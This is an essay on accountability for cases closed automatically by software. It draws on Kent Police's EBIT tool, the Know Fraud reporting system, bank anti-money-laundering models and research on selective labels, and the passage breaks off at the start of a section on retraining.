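# Accountability for automated decisions that front-line staff never see

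## Machine-closed cases and the meaning of accountability

Machine closure occurs when software closes a case, alert or report that no member of staff has examined. Police forces, banks, tax offices and benefit agencies receive more reports, alerts and claims than their staff can work through, and some let software decide which to drop. Front-line staff (the investigators, caseworkers and analysts who handle individual cases) never learn what the dropped cases contained, yet they or their unit often remain formally responsible for them. A person has nominal responsibility when the rules name them as responsible for a decision they neither made nor reviewed. What such a person can be expected to answer for, if anything, depends a good deal on what "responsible" and "accountable" mean.

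### A constructed example

A hypothetical fraud unit receives 10,000 reports from the public each month. A program, called the model, scores each report on how likely an investigation is to succeed, based on past cases. The unit's managers have chosen a threshold score. The model closes the 7,000 reports a month that fall below it, and each sender gets a standard letter. The other 3,000 go to 20 investigators, who each receive 150, or about seven per working day. Without the model, each would receive 500. An outside company, the model developer, built the software. The unit is the deploying organisation because it uses the software on real cases.

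One of the 7,000 reports came from a man who had paid a deposit to a landlord who did not exist. He included the number of the bank account he had paid into. The report scored below the threshold, and the system closed it the same night. Some months later, investigators in another city came across the same account in an unrelated case, and it turned out that a routine enquiry into the man's report would have led to the fraudster. This was a false closure, meaning a closed case that would have produced a result if staff had worked on it. The man complained, and an oversight body asked the unit to explain.

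The head of the unit can describe the policy, and the investigators can truthfully say they never received the report. The developer can reply that the model did what the contract required and that the unit chose the threshold. But nobody can give a person's reasons for judging this particular report hopeless, because no person considered it.

### What staff see

Staff can be remote from a decision in different ways, and arguments about "human oversight" often fail to distinguish them. Suppose first that the software only recommends closing the man's report, and an investigator reads the recommendation and clicks to confirm. Here staff approve an output, though their approval may be worth very little. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes Dutch student-grant officers who, by the early 1980s, could do little more than accept or reject what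 the computer proposed. They were still formally responsible for assessing each application, and although in practice they pressed a button, an officer who wanted to stop and read the file could do so.

Now suppose that the investigator sees the report and a low score, but not what produced the score. Staff in this position can disagree with the software but cannot check how it reached its result, and they may struggle to defend a decision that relies on it. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a public-sector recruiter with poor training and little time who ranks candidates with a tool that does not suit the post. When asked for her reasons, she honestly answers that the tool looked like the fairest and most accurate method available to her. They argue that no reasonable questioner should be satisfied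 with that answer, and that blaming her for poor judgement would not supply a better one.

In the fraud unit as first described, investigators never see the case, so they cannot question its score, compare the score with a report, or be careless in handling it. Remedies that help in the other situations, such as putting an explanation beside the score or allowing an extra ten minutes per case, do nothing here.

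A single organisation can contain more than one of these arrangements. The fraud unit's investigators may well see scores on the 3,000 reports that reach them while knowing nothing of the 7,000 that do not. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, a legal analysis of profiling in several stages, raises the possibility that a process involving staff is fully automated for some people. Someone watching the investigators work would see plenty of human judgement, but only on the 3,000 reports.

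The vocabulary of people "in" or "on" the loop does not settle the matter either. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a person as on the loop when the system makes decisions without them by default, but they could intervene to change a decision or the process itself, through either the software or the organisation around it. By that definition, a manager who can move the threshold is plausibly on the loop for all 7,000 closures, even without having read one. The paper also argues that a person who watches and deliberately lets an output stand does something valuable, because they would have stopped a defective one. A manager who looks only at monthly totals gives no such assurance about the man's report.

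### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Either party can be a person or an institution. In the example, the unit is the actor and the oversight body is the forum.

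Each part of the definition excludes something that organisations sometimes offer in place of accountability. A unit that publishes its monthly closure figures is being transparent, but it is not yet giving an account if no particular forum questions them. Consulting victims' groups before buying the model is participation, because accountability in this sense concerns what an actor has already done. Bovens, unlike some scholars who consider reporting and debate enough, also requires that the actor could face consequences, whether or not any are imposed, because this possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. He reads "consequences" broadly enough to include bad publicity, and an ombudsman with no power to punish can still be part of the relation if a parliament or a minister may act on the findings.

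The word "conduct" is the hardest to apply when software closes a report. When an investigator closes a report by hand, the conduct that needs explaining is the investigator's assessment of it. When software closes the report, what needs explaining is how people earlier decided to buy the model, where to set the threshold, and how much checking, if any, the closed reports would get. An oversight body that asks why a particular report was closed will hear that the score was low. It would learn more by asking why reports with that score are closed without anyone reading them.

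Different forums will ask different things anyway. A parliamentary committee may want to know why the unit drops seven reports in ten, a court whether it may lawfully do so, an auditor whether the money saved was worth the cases lost. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Forums face the reverse difficulty, the problem of many hands, when so many people contributed to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. He describes four ways round it:

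| Who answers | On what ground | In the fraud unit |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | It acted as a single body | The unit answers, and nobody has to identify an individual |
| The person at the top | Rank | The head answers outside, then questions subordinates inside |
| Any member | Membership | Any of the 20 investigators could have to answer for the closure |
| Each individual | Actual contribution | Managers answer for the threshold, the developer's staff for the model |

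Holding any member accountable is quick, but Bovens thinks it is hard to reconcile with modern moral and legal practice except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Judging individuals by what they contributed is the fairest basis for sanctions. By that standard, the investigators are not accountable for what happened to the man's report unless they had some influence over how the unit uses the model, or some warning that it was dropping good cases.

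An actor may also be present and willing to answer but have little to say. Loi and Spielkamp divide answerability into the capacity and willingness to give reasons and somebody's entitlement to demand them. Machine closure can damage both. The investigators lack the reasons. The managers and the developer may have them, but if the complaints procedure entitles the man to a reply only from the investigators' desk, he receives a reply that does not explain why the case was closed.

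Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) go further in *No One to Blame*. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they argue that in some arrangements accountability is unachievable however hard anyone tries, because no available actor can justify the conduct, submit to judgement and bear consequences. Software cannot do these things. Their remedy is to change the arrangement. Their worked case is an autonomous software agent whose operator nobody could identify. The fraud unit is much better placed, with a head, a budget and a supervisor. The stronger claim seems to fit only one part of the example, the demand for somebody's reasons for judging this one report. Meeting that demand would mean changing how the unit works.

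### Blame, liability and the duties of a post

People easily confuse accountability in Bovens's sense with causation, blame, role responsibility and legal liability, which are all also called "responsibility". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* distinguishes causing an outcome from being at fault for it. A faulty gasket can be responsible for a car breaking down without being to blame. Blame is a moral judgement on a person for what that person did or failed to do. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position, such as a doctor's duty to prescribe the right drug. The head of the fraud unit has such duties towards all 10,000 reports before anything has gone wrong with any of them. Legal liability is exposure to a legal remedy or penalty, and who bears it depends on the institution and the jurisdiction. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making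 Environments* (2026) stresses this and distinguishes legal liability from moral responsibility and from what an organisation expects of its managers.

Accountability, blame and liability do not always go together. The head might explain fully and convincingly to the oversight body that 20 people could not read everything and that the threshold was reasonable on the evidence at the time. The head would then have been accountable without being to blame. A court might conceivably order the unit to compensate the man although no individual did wrong. An engineer at the developer who concealed a known defect would deserve blame, but would not have to answer to the oversight body if its powers covered only the unit.

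People can also be given formal duties without the means to carry them out. In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on or with AI in the British public sector, using services for children with special educational needs as their case study. Participants described a "liability mismatch" between those formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or capability to act. The sample is small, and much of the discussion concerned staff using general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, so the study is weak evidence of how common the mismatch is where software closes cases. It does show that practitioners encounter responsibility in name only, even where they can see the output.

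Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes as each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires that the person had adequate control, or freedom, in acting. The knowledge condition, which philosophers call the epistemic condition, concerns what the person was aware of. The entry lists four things this may have to include, namely what one is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives. In its example, a man presses a wall button that starts a treadmill, which throws off a woman standing on it. If he thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, unless his ignorance was his own fault. Philosophers dispute nearly every detail of the knowledge condition, including whether it requires actual awareness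 at all. They also debate whether cases like the fraud unit's create "responsibility gaps", which are harms for which no one meets the usual conditions for being held responsible.

### Where the discretion went

If no investigator exercised judgement over the man's report, other people had done so earlier, in general terms. Bovens and Zouridis traced this shift in the Dutch student-grant system. Officers once had wide discretion. They might grant a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that he could pay for his own education. Automation gradually narrowed that discretion, and from 1986 clerks merely typed in the forms and the computer decided. The discretion passed to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts who turned the statute into decision rules and had to settle what its vague terms meant.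 An administrative court rejected their translation of the rules on travel expenses, an error that would have affected every case the rule covered. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), a later update, calls those who build such systems the new street-level bureaucrats, "although they never see an individual case". By then computers were deciding about 90% of the 11 million Dutch tax returns filed each year. The update also reports contrary findings: inspectors found ways to protect their leeway, and some operational staff kept a freedom of choice that the systems had merely concealed.

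Both works deal mainly with agencies that apply detailed if-then rules and are cautious about extending the argument to policing. A fraud unit's model instead predicts an outcome, so its designers must decide what counted as a "result" in past cases. If it meant a conviction, the model will tend to give low scores to types of fraud the unit seldom prosecuted, even solvable ones. The managers who set the score threshold then decide how many of these reports to drop.

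### Who is likely to complain

Much of the public argument about automated government concerns penalties and accusations, where the harm falls on the person the decision is about. A driver who gets an automated speeding fine knows about it, knows whether he was driving, and has money at stake. In the Dutch traffic system that Bovens and Zouridis studied, a human first looked at a case when someone appealed. None of this guarantees protection. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, as *When is a decision automated?* recounts, a risk assessment that did not make the final decision contributed to thousands of families falling into debt, and the authorities took more than a thousand children into care. The government resigned in 2021. Still, families in that position can hardly fail to notice that something has happened to them.

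A closure, by contrast, usually benefits the person it concerns. Here that person is the false landlord, who will keep quiet. The closure harms the man who reported him, whoever pays the next deposit, and the public. The man has his letter, but he could not have known from it that the account number was a good lead. He found out only because investigators elsewhere happened on it. Later victims do not know that his report existed. When a bank's software closes a money-laundering alert, there may be no letter and no identifiable person to send one to. Some closures do harm the person they concern. If a benefit agency closes a claim unread, for example, the claimant has as much reason to object as the driver.

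In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sinks" for systems that delegate decisions to rule books or standard procedures, so that nobody can find the source of a mistake. According to a passage quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a sink has to prevent feedback from the person affected from changing how the system operates. An agency that issues automated fines would have to block that feedback by ignoring appeals or making them difficult, but an automated closure may never produce any. A forum that waits for complaints will therefore hear about wrongful fines far more readily than about false closures. Auditors and inspectors can ask about closures without a complaint, but the unit can give them a useful answer only if it has kept the closed reports and somebody has reviewed some of them.

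## How cases are closed automatically and what staff see

The hypothetical fraud unit used one score and one threshold to decide whether to close a case. Real organisations tend to use several filters in a row, some software and some human, and whether anybody saw a closed case depends on which filter stopped it. Kent Police have a member of staff enter the facts of each case before the software scores it. In the national fraud reporting service for England and Wales, software scored the reports first and police reviewers read only some of them. A bank looking for money laundering can drop a matter before its staff would call it a case.

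### Kent Police: staff answer the questions

Kent Police, a large county force in England, introduced the Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT) across its area in January 2018, after a three-month local pilot. The tool covers minor assaults and public order offences. Recorded numbers of these offences had doubled in England and Wales in five years, mainly because the recording rules had changed, while the number that police solved had barely changed. Every case still gets a preliminary investigation. The force then uses EBIT to help decide whether to investigate further. The tool does not cover domestic abuse, hate crime or more serious assaults.

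To build the model, Kent Police took 1,004 cases from 2016, about half of which had been solved, meaning that they ended in a charge, a caution or a similar formal outcome. The force ignored anything officers had learned after the point at which a case would normally go to an investigator, so that the model would have to work with what is known at the end of a preliminary investigation. Eight facts made it into the final version:

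- the victim supports a prosecution
- there is a named suspect
- a witness is willing to cooperate
- there is useful CCTV footage
- there is evidence from police officers themselves
- there is forensic evidence
- the case has links to other cases
- the report reached the police within 28 days.

Whether the victim had been drinking and who had made the report also had some predictive value. Kent Police left both out because it would look wrong to treat drunk victims differently from sober ones or to favour some informants over others. Bovens and Zouridis saw this sort of judgement passing from caseworkers to system designers, and here the designers made it once for every later case.

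The model is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Each of the eight facts has a weight. The software adds up the weights of the facts that are present, together with a constant, and turns the sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A recent report with none of the other seven facts scores 0.01. A supportive victim and a named suspect raise the score to 0.67, above the threshold of 0.5.

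A score of 0.67 means much less than a 67% chance of solving the case, because about half the cases used to build the model were solved, against roughly one in eight of all such cases in Kent that year. Correcting for the difference makes the odds about seven times longer, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to the average chance of about one in eight. The threshold therefore roughly separated cases with better prospects than average from those with worse. Results in live use were poorer than even the corrected scores would suggest. Police solved somewhat more than one in ten of the cases scoring above 0.9.

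Kent Police chose a threshold of 0.5, but could have set it anywhere from zero, which would send every case to an investigator, to one, which would send none. The force plotted the share of cases that investigators would receive against the solvable cases it would lose, and picked a point on the curve that it could change later. In a test on 931 earlier cases, that setting sent 31% for investigation and missed 26 that police had solved.

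A member of staff in the force control room reads the record of the preliminary investigation and answers the solvability questions on screen. If the case scores above the threshold, the software recommends allocating it for investigation. If not, it displays a second set of questions about the public interest. These cover whether the same suspect has harmed this victim before, whether the victim has suffered any other crime in the past year, whether there was a position of trust between suspect and victim, and whether any named suspect has a criminal history or is on bail or on licence from prison. For some of these questions, a single yes calls for a supervisor's review, while others call for one only in pairs.

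The supervisor considers the solvability score and anything the second set of questions revealed, and can then order an investigation, refer the victim to another service or close the case. If the questions revealed nothing, the software advises the user to close the case pending further evidence, and no supervisor has to be involved.

The control-room user knows a fair amount about the case, including the answers that went into the model, but the software does not display the score. Cases scoring 0.49 and 0.01 produce the same prompt for the second set of questions, so a user with doubts about the 0.49 case cannot tell how close it came to the threshold. The force keeps the scores and answers in a database, so a manager or auditor could check them afterwards.

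With EBIT, somebody looks at the record and a person takes the final step, so it is not strictly machine closure. Its designers present it as advice to experienced professionals. They reasonably argue that it makes decisions more consistent, because the outcome for two victims with the same evidence no longer depends on which officer picks up the file. But the experienced professional is the supervisor, who sees a low-scoring case only if the answers to the public-interest questions trigger a referral. The investigators who would have worked on the other low-scoring cases never see them, so it makes little difference to them that a colleague in the control room answered some questions first.

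Staff put 7,947 cases through EBIT in its first six months, and 3,427 of them (43%) went to investigators automatically. Police later solved a small number of the others, mostly because the force reopened the case after new evidence emerged, often CCTV footage or a suspect's name. A small minority of these solved cases had originally been sent for investigation because of the public-interest questions.

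### Know Fraud: software reads first

From April 2013 until December 2025, victims of fraud in England and Wales reported it by telephone or online to Action Fraud, a national centre. Action Fraud passed the reports to the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau, which stored them in a system called Know Fraud. In the later years the City of London Police ran both bodies. The bureau's job was to find the reports worth investigating and send them to a local police force; neither body carried out investigations itself. Software did the first part of the sorting.

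Scholes (2018) describes the steps in *The scale and drivers of attrition in reported fraud and cyber crime*, a Home Office study of reports made in 2013. Know Fraud first grouped reports into networks if they shared details such as a bank account number or a suspect's name. It then applied a scoring matrix, which gave points for useful information such as a suspect's bank details, telephone number or vehicle registration. Reports above the threshold joined a queue for the bureau's crime reviewers, who decided whether there was enough for a police force to work with. Some reports joined the queue whatever their score, including those involving a loss of £100,000 or more and those about certain types of crime, such as pension fraud.

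Of the 115,991 crimes reported between April and September 2013, about 44% reached a reviewer. Of these, 60% qualified under the separate criteria and 25% by score, while the rest could not be traced to either route. However, the cases that reviewers sent to police forces had more often come in by score, so the matrix was fairly good at identifying promising reports. Reviewers told Scholes they agreed, but they also suspected that it was leaving good cases below the score threshold. One team was worried enough to read every case that scored zero or above, which created a considerable backlog.

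At least one clear problem suggested that the reviewers were right. In about 5% of the sampled reports, an important detail such as an account number appeared in the free-text description but not in the box used for the matrix, so the report scored lower than it should have. No one could correct this later, because the system accepted additions only as more free text. The man who paid a deposit to a false landlord could have given the correct account number on the first day, but if he typed it in the description, it would not have counted towards his report's score.

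When a report was closed because of a low score, its details stayed in the database, and if a later report named the same account, the two might form a network and go forward together. But the victim's letter said that the police would take no further action at that time, and nobody had any reason to open the report unless a later one was linked to it.

By 2018 the threshold for human review depended partly on staffing. HMICFRS's *Fraud* (2023), the web edition of a 2019 report by the police inspectorate for England and Wales, found that 24 crime reviewers were receiving about 7,000 reports a month, or 291 each. Some took 20 minutes and others more than two months. Reviews were running up to three months late, so the bureau raised the threshold. Know Fraud's own threshold was fixed, so the bureau applied a higher one by hand, and reviewers took no action on reports that met the system's threshold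 but not the new one. These reports are hard to classify because the software had selected them for human review and the bureau then decided not to review them.

How many reports went unread is disputed. FinanceFeeds' *Rise of the machines* reports figures from the minister Ben Wallace showing that automated systems alone assessed at least half of all reports over several years, including 2017/18. The inspectorate's chart for that year is consistent with this, with around 270,000 reports received and around 120,000 reviewed. The City of London Police gave a different account in 2019, when the consumer organisation Which? asked whether a person read every report. According to Which?'s *scam victims ignored by police fraud reporting system*, a senior officer thought that reviewers eventually got to the "vast majority" of the remaining reports, "in slower time". The force then said in writing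 that a minority might never be reviewed, where they clearly could not be taken further. It is hard to see how 24 people with a three-month backlog could also have worked through the remaining reports.

Outsiders had trouble finding out what the software looked for. The bureau's head of fraud told Which? that the score reflected how fast a network of linked reports was growing, that the victim's vulnerability was scored separately, and that a word search picked out reports mentioning things such as suicide or terrorism. He was adamant that nothing automatically separated out losses above £100,000, but Scholes had described exactly such a rule in use in 2013. The bureau may have dropped the rule by the time he spoke to Which?, but victims and local police officers had no easy way to find out.

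At the time of the inspection, neither local forces nor Action Fraud staff had direct access to Know Fraud. When victims rang Action Fraud to ask about their case, staff therefore could not tell them and directed them to an email address. Some investigators told HMICFRS they were frustrated that they could not search the system for cases they were already working on.

Police forces did get a monthly list of victims living in their area, with the type of crime and a few details about each person. One force used the list only to count victims. In another, a retired officer working for a victim-support partner rang the people on it. In 2018 he spoke to someone who had repeatedly lost thousands of pounds from a bank account while away from home. He suspected a person with access to the house. Some of the money had been spent in local shops, which might have had CCTV. A colleague asked Action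 Fraud about the case and learned that it had not met the threshold. The retired officer encouraged the victim to report it to the local force, which arrested the person he had suspected.

Which? could not establish why the software passed over this report. Plausibly, a system that searches for account numbers and names gives little weight to a pattern that a detective would notice at once. The sparse monthly list was enough to uncover a likely false closure once somebody was willing to make a phone call, but one anecdote cannot establish how often this happened.

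Cases that got past the software and the reviewers were not guaranteed an investigation either. Staff in each force decided which of the bureau's cases to take on. In one force, they filed 96% of a month's cases without further work, though most of those that inspectors examined had a good degree of evidence. "If there is an excuse not to investigate it, we will use it," one of the staff told the inspectors. These staff had the files in front of them, so having people read more of the reports below the threshold might not have led to more investigations.

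The bureau depended on forces to tell it how cases ended, and not all forces did so regularly. In all 11 forces that the inspectors visited, the number of cases the bureau recorded sending differed from the number the force recorded receiving. There was no outcome to send back for reports that no reviewer had opened.

### Reports held as a security risk

A different filter stopped several thousand reports before their solvability was assessed. After the City of London Police updated Know Fraud in October 2018, the system began to quarantine large numbers of reports, some because it had wrongly identified them as containing malicious code. HMICFRS's *Cyber* (2023), the web edition of another 2019 inspection, put the number at about 9,000 in April 2019 and 6,500 in July. No reviewer had checked these reports for lines of enquiry, the bureau had not forwarded them to local forces, even for victim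 support, and the victims had not received an acknowledgement.

A police spokesperson said the update had removed or disabled some rules, which caused the system to reject many reports (Computer Weekly, *Know Fraud database became backlog dump*). The force was working on the security settings with its supplier, IBM. By the time the inspection came out that October, the force was also saying that it monitored quarantined reports to give priority to vulnerable people.

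The threshold reflected a policy, since someone had decided that reports without certain details were not worth a reviewer's time and could be asked to defend that decision. These 9,000 victims were ignored without anyone having decided that they should be. An oversight body would therefore ask narrower questions about who tested the update and how long it took anyone to notice the backlog of reports.

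### The service that replaced it

In its follow-up, *A review of Fraud*, the inspectorate HMICFRS found that the police planned to replace the system instead of fixing it, and would have to keep using the old one until 2024. The replacement, Report Fraud, launched on 4 December 2025. The City of London Police run the new service, which replaces both Action Fraud and the bureau (Gwent Police and Crime Commissioner, *New Report Fraud service launched to tackle cyber crime and fraud*, 2025).

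The biggest change for front-line staff is access to the analysis system behind the new service, the National Crime Analysis Service, which all police forces will be able to use, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Report Fraud* (2025). Specialist officers outside the City of London were due to begin searching it directly in March, according to a January 2026 Press Association report carried in Nation.Cymru, *'No excuses' for tech firms as new UK fraud reporting service launched*. These officers had been waiting up to two weeks for the details of a case. The new service also uses AI to find connections between reports.

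Access will let an officer in Kent or Cardiff look up a report that was never sent to them, but will not by itself prompt them to do so. Reports were averaging about 40,000 a month, and the service had sent forces around 1,600 packages of information by the time of the January article. A package can combine many reports, so these figures do not show what share of reports reached forces. The City of London Police describe Report Fraud as a platform for triage as well as for reporting and intelligence, so some sorting continues. The Serious Fraud Office announcement covers access to the new system, but not how the system scores reports or whether a person reads the low-scoring ones.

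Responsibility for the service may soon change again, because overall responsibility for fraud is to move to a new National Police Service under the UK Government's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029*.

### Banks: alerts that never exist

Banks must check their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering and report what they find to a national financial intelligence unit. Software raises alerts and analysts investigate them. The Dutch Banking Association's 2026 white paper, *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*, describes how the association's members are moving from fixed rules to models that learn from past cases. The paper is the industry's account of its own methods, and is better evidence of how the systems work than of how many banks use them or how well they perform.

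A fixed rule might raise an alert whenever someone deposits more than €10,000 in cash, so a customer who deposits €9,900 on three different days does not trigger it. A model can use much more information, such as total cash over several months, payments to particular countries, sudden changes in behaviour, or the bank's existing assessment of the customer's risk. It scores every customer within its scope, and scores above the threshold generate alerts.

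When a customer falls below the threshold, the system creates no alert. This is not quite machine closure, because there is nothing to close, but it leaves even less of a record than a closed alert does, only a number in a table. If an inspector asked why the bank had closed its inquiry into such a customer, the bank could truthfully reply that it had never opened one.

### Alerts that software closes

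Automatic closure itself happens at the next stage. Rules tend to produce many alerts with innocent explanations, and a bank that has investigated enough alerts can train a second model on the results. This triage model estimates how likely each new alert is to be worth investigating. The bank sets a threshold, and the software closes alerts that score below it without an analyst handling them.

The triage model learns to predict the bank's own past behaviour. Its training examples may be alerts that analysts escalated, alerts that led to a report to the authorities, or customers whom the bank eventually dropped. The Dutch Banking Association concedes that none of these is a gold standard. The model will therefore tend to give low scores to laundering that analysts never recognised, as with the frauds that the hypothetical unit seldom prosecuted.

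The threshold depends on the bank's "risk appetite", its formal statement of how much risk it will accept, which here includes how much suspicious behaviour it is prepared to miss. A bank with enough reliable examples might aim to catch 95% of the cases worth investigating, accepting that it will miss one in twenty of those it knows how to recognise.

The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, defends this kind of trade-off in *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*. The group accepts that a new system may not catch everything that banks used to treat as suspicious, but argues that the old "drag net" filled the authorities' files with reports of doubtful value. This argument has considerable merit, because reports that police can't use are worth little and take time away from better ones. However, banks pay to investigate alerts,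 while most of the harm from undetected laundering falls on other people, so banks are not impartial judges of where to draw the line.

Supervisors have encouraged the use of models in general terms. In guidance quoted by the Dutch Banking Association, the Dutch central bank acknowledges that models help institutions detect and investigate suspicious patterns. But the quoted passage is about detecting more suspicious activity, and a bank could not safely read it as approval of any particular threshold for closing alerts unread.

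### What bank staff see

Analysts see fairly full information about the alerts that reach them. In the white paper's example, a customer scores 0.97, and the screen shows 80% of the score as coming from cash paid in over the last three months, 15% from round amounts and 3% from cash withdrawn. The analyst can start with the cash deposits and check whether the explanation is sound.

For everything else, the white paper assigns the explaining to other people. The model's owners are supposed to be able to show when it does *not* produce an alert, both overall and case by case, so that auditors can check. Compliance staff get an analysis of which risks the model covers and what it may be missing. Developers, validators and regulators get the technical documentation. This division makes some sense, since an analyst could do little with an explanation of why there was no alert. But it means that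 the people with the most practical knowledge of laundering see only what the model has already flagged.

Case-by-case explanation also works less well where it would matter most, when a bank discovers that its model missed a case worth investigating. The bank will want to know what kind of laundering was involved, but the Dutch Banking Association warns against using the model's own explanation to find out, because the score was too low to indicate anything meaningful about the customer's behaviour. An analyst has to read the file and decide. A model owner may therefore be able to list the factors behind a low score but not explain what was going on in the account.

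Staff see some of the closed alerts. Where software closes obvious false alarms, the business teams and the separate risk and compliance teams both check some at random, and banks can also investigate a sample of customers who never generated an alert. The samples are usually small, and the reviews are often quicker than a normal investigation. A bank that makes these checks is still in a better position than the fraud bureau was, because someone routinely opens a few of the cases.

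In Dutch banks an analyst, not a model, makes the decision to report a customer to the authorities, and the white paper stresses that this involves meaningful human intervention. Not every decision to leave a customer alone involves an analyst. That is understandable if the aim is to protect customers from unfounded suspicion, but it means that anyone trying to reconstruct why a launderer went unnoticed may find no record of human reasoning.

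### AI agents and whole investigations

The next step would be an AI agent that investigates alerts itself, gathering and weighing the customer's records, writing up a conclusion, and then closing or escalating the alert. The Dutch white paper uses "agent" differently, to mean a small model that doesn't investigate but scores a single type of risk, such as the splitting of cash deposits, and passes the result to another model.

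Banks and supervisors have published little evidence that agents close whole alerts unaided. Industry bodies describe more modest uses. The Wolfsberg Group suggests that large language models could pick out the signals behind an alert, write a summary for the investigator and propose next steps. The Dutch Banking Association refers to "semi-automatic" case handling, and treats the automatic filing of reports as a future possibility that would need strict quality checks.

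An analyst who receives a case with a machine-written summary can open the underlying records if the summary looks wrong, but may not do so often when short of time. If the bank later let the agent close alerts it classified as harmless, the analyst would no longer receive them, and the files would contain summaries that nobody had read of investigations that no person had carried out. These summaries would look much more like a person's reasons than a score of 0.03 does, so an auditor could find it harder to notice that no person had been involved.

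The table sets out who could see what in each system once a case had fallen below the threshold.

| | EBIT in Kent, 2018 | Know Fraud, at the 2018 inspection | Bank monitoring, as Dutch banks describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The case** | The control-room user, and a supervisor if the public-interest answers require it. No investigator. | No crime reviewer or investigator. The local force had an entry on a monthly victim list. | No analyst, apart from random checks and samples. |
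| **The score** | Supervisors take it into account. The control-room user does not see it. | The bureau. Forces and Action Fraud staff had no direct access. | Model owners. Analysts see scores only for alerts that reach them. |
| **The reasons** | The user knows the questions and answers, but not the score they produced. | The bureau knew the scoring criteria. The victim had a standard letter. | Model owners, though explanations are unreliable at low scores. Compliance staff see overall coverage. |
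| **The eventual outcome** | The force can compare stored scores with results. A closed case has a further result only if police reopen it. | None for an unread report, unless a later link revived it and a force reported back. | None, unless a check or a later investigation brings the customer to light. |

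## Why wrong closures stay hidden and how to measure them

When software closes a case that an investigator could have solved, the file shows a low score and a closing date, just as it would for a correct closure. To count these false closures, managers have to send some of the closed cases to staff anyway. They can count wasted investigations from ordinary records, which show the hours spent on a hopeless case and the lack of a result.

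### Outcomes exist only for cases that staff worked on

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as whether police solved a case. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which coined the term, illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to return only if the judge releases them. Judges do not choose whom to release at random, so the released defendants are a poor guide to the detained ones. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives an example from child welfare that is closer to machine closure. Some outcomes, such as a child's placement in foster care, are recorded only for reports that the agency decided to investigate.

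*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) puts the problem in a short formula:

Y = Z × Y*

In the fraud unit, Y* is 1 if working on a report would produce a result, and 0 if not. Z is 1 if staff work on the report, and 0 if they don't. Y is the recorded result. For a closed report Z is 0, so Y is 0 whatever the value of Y*. A database that stores "no result" for every closed report therefore doesn't distinguish reports that would have produced nothing from reports that nobody worked on.

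D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem as a student, while advising a company that made very small loans. D'Amour could check the lending model when it rejected applicants whom the company's loan officers had approved, because those borrowers had either repaid or defaulted, but not when it approved applicants whom the officers had rejected, because they had never received loans.

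The fraud unit's managers are in much the same position when they consider moving the threshold. They can look up how investigators fared with the reports that a higher threshold would close, but they have no results for the reports that a lower one would keep open. Good results just above the threshold might suggest that reports just below it are also worth investigating, but that is a guess. The records therefore provide much better evidence for closing more reports than for closing fewer.

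### Why statistical corrections run out

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) write that unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions are one of the things that make machine learning valuable in practice. Most statistical methods for producing such estimates need some similar cases to have been decided the other way.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between judges to work around the missing outcomes of detained defendants. Their method, contraction, starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judges, since the outcomes of those cases are known. The model then selects the riskiest of them for detention until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. If a smaller share of the remaining defendants failed to return than of those the stricter judge released, the model performed better than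 that judge.

Software with a single threshold offers no lenient judge to start from, because it treats all reports with the same score alike. A past change of policy can sometimes stand in for one. Before the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau manually raised its threshold, reviewers read the reports that it later dropped, so some outcomes for those scores should exist. The team that once read every report scoring zero or above was also a kind of lenient judge. But this evidence becomes outdated, and it covers only the scores that reviewers used to read.

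*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows which assumptions would allow an exact estimate. One is that, among cases with the same recorded details, those that staff worked on resemble those they did not. Human decision-makers often violate this assumption, since a judge may react to something in the courtroom that nobody writes down. Software that decides purely on recorded details satisfies it if the analyst has the same details. The other assumption, known as overlap, is that every type of case has some chance of being worked on. A fixed threshold violates overlap because reports below it have no chance of being worked on.

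*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) likewise argues that the standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision. It suggests using expert judgement to fill in some of the missing outcomes, in types of case where experts consistently agree. That only works if experts have seen such cases, so a unit that automated its closures years ago would have to go back to old files.

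Without either assumption, an analyst can only state the best and worst possibilities. Suppose the fraud unit's investigators get a result from 300 of their 3,000 reports each month. If nobody opens any of the 7,000 closed reports, anywhere from none to all of them could be false closures. Random review narrows this range by giving every closed report a known chance of a full examination, which restores the overlap that the threshold removed. German tax law already requires a form of random review.

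### Retraining on the tool's own records

Organisations retrain their models on recent cases to keep up with changes in crime or customer behaviour. If the model has already processed those cases, retraining can make its mistakes harder to find.

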